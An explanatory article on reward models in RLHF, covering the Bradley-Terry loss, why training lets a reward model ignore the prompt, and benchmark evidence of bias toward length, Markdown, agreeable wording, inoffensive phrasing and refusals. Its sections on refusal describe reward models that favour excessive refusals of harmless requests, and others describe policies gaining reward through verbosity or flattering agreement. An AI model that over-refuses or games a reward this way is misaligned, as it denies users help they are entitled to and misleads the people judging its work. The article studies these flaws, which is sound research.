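# Reward models that score the response and neglect the prompt

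## How reward models are trained and used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a number that predicts human preference. The prompt here means everything the response answers: instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and the current request. Developers train language models to produce responses that score highly, so an error in the reward model can spread into the language model's behaviour. One such error is prompt neglect, in which the reward model ranks two responses in the same order even after the prompt changes in a way that should change the order. For example, it might score the longer of two answers higher whether the user wants a full explanation or a single sentence.

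Reward models became a standard tool through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The method relies on comparisons partly because people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than an expert can write a good one.

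### From a comparison to a score

In an invented example, the prompt is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky looks blue. One response correctly says, in a single sentence, that air scatters short wavelengths of light more strongly than long ones. The other is also correct but runs to four paragraphs with headings. An annotator reads the prompt and both responses and picks the single sentence. The resulting record contains the prompt x, the chosen response y_w (w for winner) and the rejected response y_l (l for loser). It usually doesn't include the annotator's reason, which here is that the prompt asked for one sentence.

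The best-known early description of training a reward model at scale is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts to train the reward model behind InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The team kept all pairs from one prompt in the same training batch, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset.

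Preference labels of this kind are noisy. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, the reward models correctly predicted the preferences of annotators whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, describes a common variant in which a language model replaces the human annotator to save money.

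### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y under prompt x. The model then sets

P(y_w preferred to y_l, given x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. Its sign gives the reward model's preference and its size gives the strength of that preference. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability,

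loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible.

Suppose the reward model gives the one-sentence answer about the sky a score of 1.5 and the four-paragraph answer 0.5. The gap is 1, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the single sentence is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −1, the probability about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Widening the original gap from 1 to 3 lowers the loss to about 0.05. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and the Bradley-Terry model as only a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful mainly because it yields a simple loss.

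The loss depends on the scores only through their difference, and this leaves something undetermined. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score:

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

Adding c(x) to both scores changes neither the gap nor the loss. With c(x) = 10 for the sky prompt, the scores become 11.5 and 10.5, but the gap is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. The preference data therefore provide no basis for comparing a score of 11.5 under one prompt with a score of 2 under another, because only reward gaps under a single prompt reflect preferences. More data would not remove this ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough annotated comparisons, the estimated reward approaches the true one, but only up to an additive constant. Developers set the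 constant by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by the annotators averaged zero.

If the score contains a term b(y) that depends only on the response, such as a length bonus, that term adds b(y_w) − b(y_l) to the gap. It cancels only if both responses get the same bonus. In the sky example, a length bonus shifts the gap towards the four-paragraph answer by the same amount whether or not the prompt asked for four paragraphs.

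### What the reward model computes

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced. That layer normally turns the model's internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Ouyang and colleagues removed it and trained the model to output a single number. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of the design, in which the prompt and the response enter the model as one joined text and a linear projection maps the representation in the final layer to a score. Because it starts as a language model, the reward model has a good deal of knowledge about language and the world before it sees any preference data.

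The prompt is part of the input, so the reward model has the information it needs to detect that a user wanted one sentence, but it may not use it. The loss falls as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses widens, regardless of what produces the gap. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the loss can fall even if the model ignores the prompt.

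A scalar reward model gives each response a number without seeing the alternatives. A pairwise reward model takes the prompt and two responses and picks the better response. A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, from which a program extracts a verdict or a score. Wu's survey shows that these labels overlap, because a generative model can either grade one response or compare two. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the most common generative type is the "LLM-as-a-judge", a language model instructed to evaluate the answers. Mao and colleagues confine their main analysis to scalar models with the design described above, so their results may not apply to judges that write out their reasons.

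### Three uses of the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model (called the policy in this setting) receives a prompt, writes a response and gets the reward model's score. An algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. They also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. In symbols, the policy maximises the average of

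r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The free term c(x) does no harm here, because Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions which differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), removes the term more directly. It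 draws a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction cancels any shift common to the whole group, but it does not cancel a length bonus if the responses differ in length.

Best-of-N sampling does not itself change the language model's parameters. The model writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Developers can return that response to the user, or they can collect the top responses from many prompts and fine-tune the language model on them, which is called rejection sampling. Here too, only comparisons between responses to the same prompt matter, but the selection is severe. With N = 16, the system discards fifteen responses based only on the reward model's scores.

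The third use is to label pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the policy on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum over every possible response that scales the probabilities to one. It is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the rewards of two responses to that prompt are subtracted. This leaves a Bradley-Terry loss in which β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities replaces the score. DPO can avoid computing Z(x) because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the loss, which is also why scores under different prompts can't be compared.

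DPO still needs preference pairs, which a reward model can supply cheaply. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, score them, and label a high-scoring one as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected. *RightDiff* (2026) compares different sources of preferences in a broadly similar way, aligning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each. The sources include two scalar reward models and GPT-4o's judgements. If a reward model gives the higher score to the four-paragraph answer to the one-sentence request, that mistake becomes a training label, and nothing later in the procedure corrects it.

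### What the common benchmarks measure

RewardBench, introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), tests reward models directly. Its main set has 2,985 prompts, each with a verified better response and a worse one, in sections for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model scores the two responses separately and earns a point when the better one gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. In the difficult chat section, some of the worse responses look polished but answer a slightly different prompt. The leading open model in the paper scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 76.8% on difficult chat. Those responses may not explain the whole drop, because the difficult section also contains pairs of nearly equal quality.

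*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Most of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. One of the six sections adds an exact constraint to the prompt, such as a ban on the letter "u". The top reward model overall scored 66.3% on this section, against 98.4% on a section where the wrong responses are off topic. The constraint appears only in the prompt, so a model cannot reliably find the right answer without reading the prompt. A low score may also mean that the model read the constraint but failed to check it correctly.

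Benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness better in best-of-N sampling than in PPO training. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on other tasks. The correlation was much weaker in PPO training with 17 reward models. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some high-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different family of language models than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the original RewardBench score and results after RLHF among the top models.

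AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench test the trained language model, so they measure the reward model only indirectly. In AlpacaEval 2, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much the win rate depended on length. Prompting the baseline to be verbose instead of concise raised its own win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. They fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. With this correction, the same change of prompt raised the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models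 by human users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Papers that cite AlpacaEval 2 often give both win rates, and the length-controlled one is safer to rely on when training with the reward model may have made the policy verbose.

MT-Bench consists of multi-turn conversations, which a GPT-4 judge rates on a scale up to 10. For follow-up questions, the prompt includes the earlier turns. The judge in both benchmarks is a language model with its own preferences, so a policy can gain points by matching those preferences.

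### Reward models in 2026

RLHF is now one of several methods used after a language model's initial training. Lambert's current edition lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which applies to tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as many mathematics problems. Learned reward models are still used where no such check exists, which includes most matters of style, tone and helpfulness.

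Reward model design is also shifting towards generative models. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative model on the same preference data. The generative model was clearly better at ranking responses, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used it for reinforcement learning. They traced the loss to how they converted its written verdicts into numbers. Scoring each response by how many others it beat worked better than using the generative model's probabilities, and raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 result from 35.8% to 41.3%.

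Scalar models are still competitive. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, a scalar model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model reached 69.97% accuracy on pairs, against 69.77% for a generative judge with 235 billion parameters. The scalar model's rankings were also far more consistent, at 57.95% against 16.34%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tries to remove biases from reward models, still starts from the Bradley-Terry loss and a public preference dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference. Such published work deals largely with open models. Lambert remarks that much of the leading research stays inside large technology companies. It is hard for outsiders to judge how far those companies' private reward models share the faults of the public ones.

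## Response-only features and when they mislead

A response-only feature is a property of a response that a reader could determine without seeing the prompt. Formally, it is a function f(y) of the response y alone, so its value does not depend on the prompt x. Examples include word count and the presence of a numbered list or a slur. Whether a response is too long is not a response-only feature, because it depends on how much the user asked for. Whether it is relevant or follows instructions also depends on the prompt.

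Some of these features are useful to a reward model. Garbled text is bad for almost any prompt, so a model that always penalizes it will seldom be wrong. The amount a feature adds to the score regardless of the prompt is part of the prompt-free reward. This fixed amount misleads when the feature's value depends on the prompt.

### Readable, predictive and causal features

Three claims about a feature are easy to confuse: that a reader can find it in the response alone, that it predicts preference, and that it causes preference. A feature predicts preference if the chosen responses in a dataset tend to have more of it than the rejected ones. It causes preference if annotators would choose differently when someone altered the feature and left the rest of the response as it was. A simple count can establish prediction, but establishing causation requires a controlled comparison, and the result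 may differ from one prompt to the next.

Suppose annotators compare answers to a question about descaling a kettle and choose the ones that include every step. Complete answers run longer, so length predicts their choices. But these annotators would still reject an incomplete answer padded with pleasantries, so length is a spurious cue here. If the user asked for an 800-word essay, however, length is itself a reason to reject a 200-word one. Annotators may also reward length for its own sake, perhaps because they are in a hurry and a long answer looks thorough. Length then causes the label without making the answer better.

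Like length, bold text and lists suit some prompts better than others. They help a reader compare six phones but look out of place in a letter of condolence. A stock opening such as "Great question!" is harder to justify for any prompt, but it can also predict preference. If a strong language model wrote most of the chosen responses and usually began that way, the opening would be a sign that a response came from the stronger model. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar concern about benchmarks that pair a strong model's responses with a weak model's, because a reward model could do well on them by recognising the strong model's style.

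A reward model can detect tone from the response alone, but it needs the prompt to determine whether agreement is deserved. "You're right, those two medicines are safe together" is a good reply if the user named a safe pair and a dangerous one if the pair is unsafe. A reward model that gives a constant bonus for agreeable wording would favour this reply in both cases.

Fluency is a good reason to prefer a response under nearly every prompt, with exceptions such as a request for an exact transcript of someone's hesitant speech. But it doesn't help distinguish a true answer from a false one when both are fluent.

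A factual error can also be a response-only feature if the response states the false claim in full. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false under any prompt, yet the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the true version 4.48 and the false one 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66. In this single example, the error changed the score by only 0.01, even though it was present in the response itself, while the added clause changed it by 0.19.

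Even a false statement is sometimes the right response. Liu and colleagues produced their false responses by prompting GPT-4o to introduce one error into a sentence, and a true sentence would have been the wrong response to that prompt.

Other errors are errors only because of what the prompt requests. In one RM-Bench prompt, the user asks for a Python function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The rejected answer uses Python's built-in `round`, which rounds halves to the nearest even integer and returns 14. The same code would be correct for a user who wanted halves rounded to the even integer. A longer version of the rejected answer also includes the claim that `round` rounds halves away from zero, which is false regardless of the prompt.

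### Length and formatting in RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model still picks the correct response when the wrong one is longer or more heavily formatted. It covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, both written by GPT-4o except in the harmful-request part of the safety set. For chat, human annotators checked that the chosen response was accurate and that the rejected one contained the planted error. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. They report 129 chat prompts in one place and 183 in another. *Patterning in Practice* uses the smaller figure, for a total of 1,327 prompts across the benchmark.

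GPT-4o's original responses were long and used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. The team had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarise that version to make a short one. In the chat set, the correct responses average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 when summarised.

The correct and wrong responses to each prompt come in three versions each, which gives nine pairings. Easy accuracy averages the three pairings in which the correct response is more elaborate in style. Normal accuracy covers the three with matching styles, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong response is more elaborate. A reward model that gave no weight to style would score about the same on all three measures.

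Few models came close to that in 2024. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40, and the one with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the true answer in 94.7% of easy chat pairs and 80.0% of normal ones, where the styles matched. On hard pairs, where the false answer had the more elaborate style, it scored 33.9%, which is worse than guessing.

This comes close to the controlled comparison that a causal claim needs, although it concerns the reward model's preferences, not people's. The control has two flaws. Summarising a correct answer removes content as well as words, so the short version contains less information. The plain false chat responses also average 406 tokens, against 351 for the true ones, so the false answer is still slightly longer on average in normal pairs. Neither flaw seems large enough to explain a fall from 80% to 34%, since a less informative correct answer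 is still better than a false one.

Some models had the opposite bias. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard pairs across all subjects, so it did better when the correct response was plainer. A high score on hard pairs can therefore come from a preference for short answers, so the gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better sign of style bias than hard accuracy alone.

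The preference data appear to strongly affect the size of this gap. Liu and colleagues tested four 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different dataset. The model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena scored 87.0% on easy pairs and 15.5% on hard ones. The model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, scored 69.2% and 49.7%. Its gap was smaller, but it was still inaccurate, scoring only 61.4% when styles matched.

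Later models do much better on hard pairs, as the table shows. The scores are percentages and cover all four subjects.

| Reward model | Reported by | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
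| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 15.9 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 15.6 |

The last two are generative reward models. They do far better on hard pairs than the leading scalar model of 2024, but the best scalar model in the table beats them both. The language model a reward model starts from evidently matters, although *Skywork-Reward-V2* stresses the quality of the preference data over the strength of that starting model. Its two 8-billion-parameter versions differ by 16 points on hard pairs, and according to *One Bias After Another* (2026), the models in this series share a training pipeline but start from different language models.

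All the later models in the table still score at least ten points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones. RM-Bench has been public since 2024, so developers could have tuned their models to it. It also covers only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one Tulu model strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation, a style bias the benchmark does not measure. They also suspect that reward models may favour particular phrases, such as "think step by step".

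In an experiment with four reward models, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of policies trained with those models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. The estimate is uncertain because the experiment included so few reward models (p = 0.07).

### Offensive wording

Offensive wording is a good reason to mark a response down under most prompts, but it can mislead when the user has asked about the offensive material itself. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and the response includes a slur, no likely detail of the prompt would excuse it. But a moderator reviewing an appeal may need to know which term in a post broke the rules, and a student may ask why an old expression is a slur. A response that avoids the word, or the stereotype behind it, can fail to answer them.

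Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, studied how reward models score explanations of hateful posts. They started from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of social media posts in which annotators wrote out the stereotype that a post implies. From it they selected 30,899 posts, with offensive and inoffensive ones in roughly equal number. Four language models then wrote three explanations of why each post is or isn't offensive:

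- For the post-only explanation, the language model saw nothing but the post.
- For the label-informed explanation, it also saw whether annotators considered the post offensive.
- For the stereotype-informed explanation, it also saw the targeted group and the stereotype.

The resulting dataset, SBIC-Explain, contains 370,788 explanations.

One post jokes that paracetamol tablets are white "because they work". None of its words are offensive, but the insult depends on a stereotype about race and work that the reader has to supply. The post-only explanation described the joke as harmless wordplay, while the stereotype-informed one stated the stereotype. ArmoRM, one of the two reward models in the study, scored the post-only explanation 0.140 and the stereotype-informed one 0.037.

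The other reward model was URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B. Both received a prompt that asked why the post is or isn't offensive, followed by the post. On offensive posts, ArmoRM scored the stereotype-informed explanation above the post-only one in 34% of cases, and URM did so in 25%. They scored the stereotype-informed explanation above the label-informed one in 28% and 23% of cases, respectively. The effect looks weaker in the study's headline results, which pool offensive and inoffensive posts, because ArmoRM scored the stereotype-informed explanation above the post-only one in 49% of the pooled cases.

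Human annotators leaned slightly the other way. Vecchi and colleagues had crowdworkers rank the three explanations for each of 200 cases by how faithfully they explained the post, and discarded 257 of the 600 annotations for poor quality. On offensive posts, the remaining annotators preferred the stereotype-informed explanation to the post-only one 60% of the time, and to the label-informed one 59% of the time. They put all three in the expected order in only 21% of cases, compared with about 17% for random ranking. The two reward models therefore seem to depart from people's average preference, but the "better" explanation for any single post is only a rough guess.

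#### Whether offensiveness explains the low scores

Vecchi and colleagues argue that safety training has taught reward models to penalise offensive content even when an explanation needs it. The study does not isolate that cause, because the explanations it compares also differ in several other ways.

Length is one response-only feature. The stereotype-informed explanations are shorter on average than the post-only ones for all four language models that wrote them. The averages are 124 and 161 words for Falcon 3, and 79 and 103 for Phi-4. A reward model that simply prefers longer text would produce some of the same rankings. The stereotype-informed explanations are also harder to read by standard formulas and more repetitive across posts.

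The verdict can also change. In the paracetamol example, the joke is harmless according to the post-only explanation but racist according to the stereotype-informed one. ArmoRM's input included the post but not the annotators' notes, so it had no independent support for the second reading. Another post jokes that a pastor took the phrase "I feel you" too literally. In the stereotype-informed explanation, this joke portrays Christian leaders as sexual predators. A reward model that gives this explanation a low score may be penalizing the subject matter, or it may have treated the joke as innocent.

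To test their hypothesis, the team ran existing offensiveness classifiers on the explanations and compared the results with the rewards. For stereotype-informed explanations, ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.45 with how inoffensive the text was, and URM's had one of 0.37. These figures compare scores across different posts, and therefore across different prompts. ArmoRM's score correlated almost as strongly (0.39) with how inoffensive the post itself was, so part of the relationship may reflect which post the explanation was about rather than how the explanation was worded.

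Vecchi and colleagues also used the four language models as judges. The judges ranked a richer explanation above a plainer one in only 11% to 19% of cases, depending on the pair. The correlation between their scores and inoffensive wording was 0.13, so a penalty for offensive words is unlikely to explain much of this result.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a set of manual rewrites in which the team removed references to stereotypes from some explanations. ArmoRM's scores rose by 37% on average, but percentages are a poor measure here because some scores are close to zero. One went from 0.0015 to about 0.03, which the paper records as an increase of more than 1,700%. The score rises by between 0.02 and 0.05 in all four published pairs. However, the rewrites are also shorter and more hedged than the originals ("is considered offensive" becomes "may be considered offensive"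 or similar), and they no longer name the targeted group. A stricter test would replace only the offensive words and keep the length, certainty and information the same.

The results are consistent with a penalty for offensive content, and the rewrites make one plausible for ArmoRM. They do not measure the penalty's size. They also do not show that it ignores the prompt, because every prompt in the study asked for the same kind of explanation. To test that, researchers would need to score the same offensive sentence under a prompt that calls for it and one that does not.

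#### HARM

The reward model that Vecchi and colleagues built in response, HARM (Hate-Aware Reward Model), leaves ArmoRM unchanged and combines its outputs differently. ArmoRM produces 19 separate scores for qualities such as coherence, complexity and safety. HARM passes them through two small scoring units, one meant for inoffensive posts and one for offensive posts, and computes

R = β(p₁ · s_pos + p₂ · s_neg).

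Here s_pos is the score from the unit for inoffensive posts, s_neg is the score from the unit for offensive ones, p₁ and p₂ are weights that add up to one, and β sets the scale. HARM learns all of these with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating the richer explanation as the winner of each pair. An additional loss pushes the weights to follow SBIC's offensiveness labels. Together, these components add 841 parameters.

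On offensive posts, HARM scored the stereotype-informed explanation above the post-only one in 87% of cases, against 34% for ArmoRM. A simpler version with 21 parameters, which only reweights ArmoRM's 19 scores, reached 82%. Those scores therefore contained most of the information needed to recover the intended order, but ArmoRM's usual way of combining them usually reversed it.

HARM's accuracy is hard to interpret because the team trained and tested it on the assumption that the richer explanation is always better. People agreed with that assumption for only 60% of offensive posts. If that proportion holds across the dataset, HARM could match people's choices on at most 73% of these pairs, and ArmoRM on at most 74%. Only a direct comparison with human choices could show which is closer to them. On the paracetamol joke, HARM gave its highest score to the label-informed explanation, which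 garbles the stereotype.

HARM also may not have learned to judge the post separately from the explanation. The weight on its unit for offensive posts should depend on how offensive the post is, which is the same for all three explanations. But that weight's correlation with SBIC's labels is 0.59 when HARM scores the post-only explanation and 0.82 when it scores the stereotype-informed one, so HARM evidently takes part of this signal from the response. Vecchi and colleagues present HARM as a tool for evaluating explanations under one set of annotations, and they have not used it to train a language model.

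### Refusal

A refusal looks safe but can still be the wrong answer, whereas offensive wording is usually bad but occasionally necessary. A sentence such as "I can't help with that" is easy to recognise without the prompt. Refusing is right when the user wants to get past a bank's security system, but wrong when the user wants to bomb an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3.

RM-Bench has one set of prompts that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. The first contains 284 harmful requests. Its correct responses are GPT-4o's refusals, and its incorrect ones come from a version of Llama 3.1 modified to comply with any request. The second contains 157 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Its correct responses are GPT-4o's helpful answers, and its incorrect ones are refusals that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be excessively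 cautious. A reward model that always favoured refusals would score 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless questions.

Two of the chat models that Liu and colleagues tested as reward models show why harmful and harmless requests need separate scores. When styles matched, StableLM 2 12B Chat was right on 99.1% of harmful requests and 38.2% of harmless ones, so it tended to favour refusals. A Tulu model trained with DPO on Chatbot Arena data was right on 29.8% of harmful requests and 94.3% of harmless ones, so it tended to favour compliance. Their combined safety scores were similar, at 65.2% and 62.3%, even though the two models fail in opposite directions. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B did well on both kinds of request, with averages of 98.3% and 93.1%.

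Later publications often report only the combined score. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, for example, reports 92.7% for BR-RM-Qwen-8B and 93.9% for RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B. If the two sets count equally, as they did in 2024, BR-RM-Qwen-8B must have scored at least 85% on each, so it can't have a strong general preference for either refusing or complying.

On safety prompts, style affects the better models less than it does in chat. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B still scored the refusal higher for 97.2% of harmful requests when the harmful response was more elaborate. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong responses only in the safety set, while the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. In weaker models, style outweighs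 content. For a Tulu model trained with DPO on the Nectar dataset, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 97.1% when the refusal was more elaborate to 39.4% when the harmful response was. On harmless requests, it fell from 98.3% to 33.1%.

A reward model could score well on both sets without seeing the prompt, by ranking harmless help above refusals and refusals above harmful help. It could do this from the responses alone, since a guide to robbing a bank is recognisably harmful and tips for a video game are recognisably harmless. To rule this out, a test would have to keep the same two responses and change only the request.

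## Why the training loss allows a model to ignore the prompt

Ordinary preference data rarely contain the same two responses under two different prompts, and the usual explanation of prompt neglect starts from this fact. Mao and colleagues give the core of the argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The loss for a pair depends only on the reward gap, so anything that widens the gap in favour of the chosen response lowers the loss.
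2. Nearly every pair of responses in a dataset appears with only one prompt.
3. A function that sees only the responses can therefore fit the labels.

Such a function is prompt-blind, meaning that it gives a response the same score under every prompt.

### The loss and the source of the gap

The first premise follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the prompt is "Explain magnetism to a child". Response A uses fridge magnets and plain words, response B uses electron spin, and the annotator picks A. If a reward model ignores the prompt and scores A at +2 and B at −2, the gap is 4, the predicted probability that A wins is 0.98, and the loss is 0.018. A reward model that gave the same two scores because the prompt contains the word "child" would have exactly the same loss.

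The training signal does not depend on the source of the gap either. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is −σ(−gap). If the gap is the sum of a part that comes from the responses alone and a part that depends on the prompt, the loss has the same derivative with respect to each part. This derivative also shrinks in magnitude as the gap grows, from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.018 at a gap of 4. If a simple feature such as word length has already produced a gap of 4, the pair's signal for learning anything about audiences is about 28 times weaker than it was at the start.

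*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also points out that the label doesn't include the annotator's reason, so the model has to infer it from patterns across similar examples. The Bradley-Terry formula puts no restriction on r(x, y), so a Bradley-Terry reward model can rank A first for a child and B first for a physicist. The paper therefore goes too far when it claims that such models suit only surface-level qualities that matter in every context, such as politeness or detail.

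### How often a pair appears under a second prompt

Mao and colleagues defend the second premise, a claim about datasets, by arguing that the number of possible responses is so much larger than any dataset that two records seldom contain the same pair. This is plausible for free text. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) studies two collections of rated conversations: PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs from 27,000 conversation turns, and COMMUNITY, with 137,000 pairs from 46,000 turns. One prompt thus supplies several pairs, but the model doesn't need the prompt to rank them, since a fixed score for each response can reproduce any consistent ranking of the responses to a single prompt.

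Short answers such as "Yes" and "No" recur under thousands of questions, and the correct one changes from question to question, so a reward model that ignores the prompt cannot fit all the labels. Stock refusals recur too, but repetition only forces the model to use the prompt if the preferred response also changes. If "No" were preferred to "Yes" every time, the model could still fit the labels without using the prompt.

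The magnetism example shows what happens when it does change. Under the prompt "Explain magnetism to a physicist", B is the better response, but the prompt-blind scores still favour A with probability 0.98. The loss on this record is 4.018. If both prompts appear equally often, a prompt-blind function with gap g has an average loss of

½ log(1 + e^(−g)) + ½ log(1 + e^g).

The average loss is smallest at g = 0, where it equals log 2, or 0.693, the same as for a coin toss. No prompt-blind function can do better, and the original gap of 4 gives a much higher loss of 2.018. A reward model that uses the prompt can reverse the scores for the physicist and get a loss of 0.018 on both records, so the ordinary loss penalises prompt neglect heavily on data like these.

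The penalty shrinks quickly when one prompt dominates. If a share p of the records has the child prompt, the best prompt-blind gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and the lowest possible average loss is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This comes to 0.325 when 90% of records have the child prompt, and 0.056 when 99% do. Most pairs have no reversed partner. If balanced reversals made up 2% of a dataset and a prompt-blind function fitted everything else perfectly, its average loss over the dataset would be only 0.014.

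Similar averaging occurs when the data lacks information, such as the standard an annotator was applying. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning then combines the conflicting labels according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. A prompt-blind function lacks the prompt in the same way, so the best it can learn for a repeated pair is an average over that pair's prompts.

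### Fitting the labels and predicting new ones

A lookup table with one score for each response would fit the training labels without using the prompt, provided that no response pair recurs with conflicting labels. But the table would be useless on new pairs, and real reward models do better than chance on those. To pass an ordinary test, a model that ignores the prompt must use features of the response that also predict the labels of unseen pairs, as length and formatting often do.

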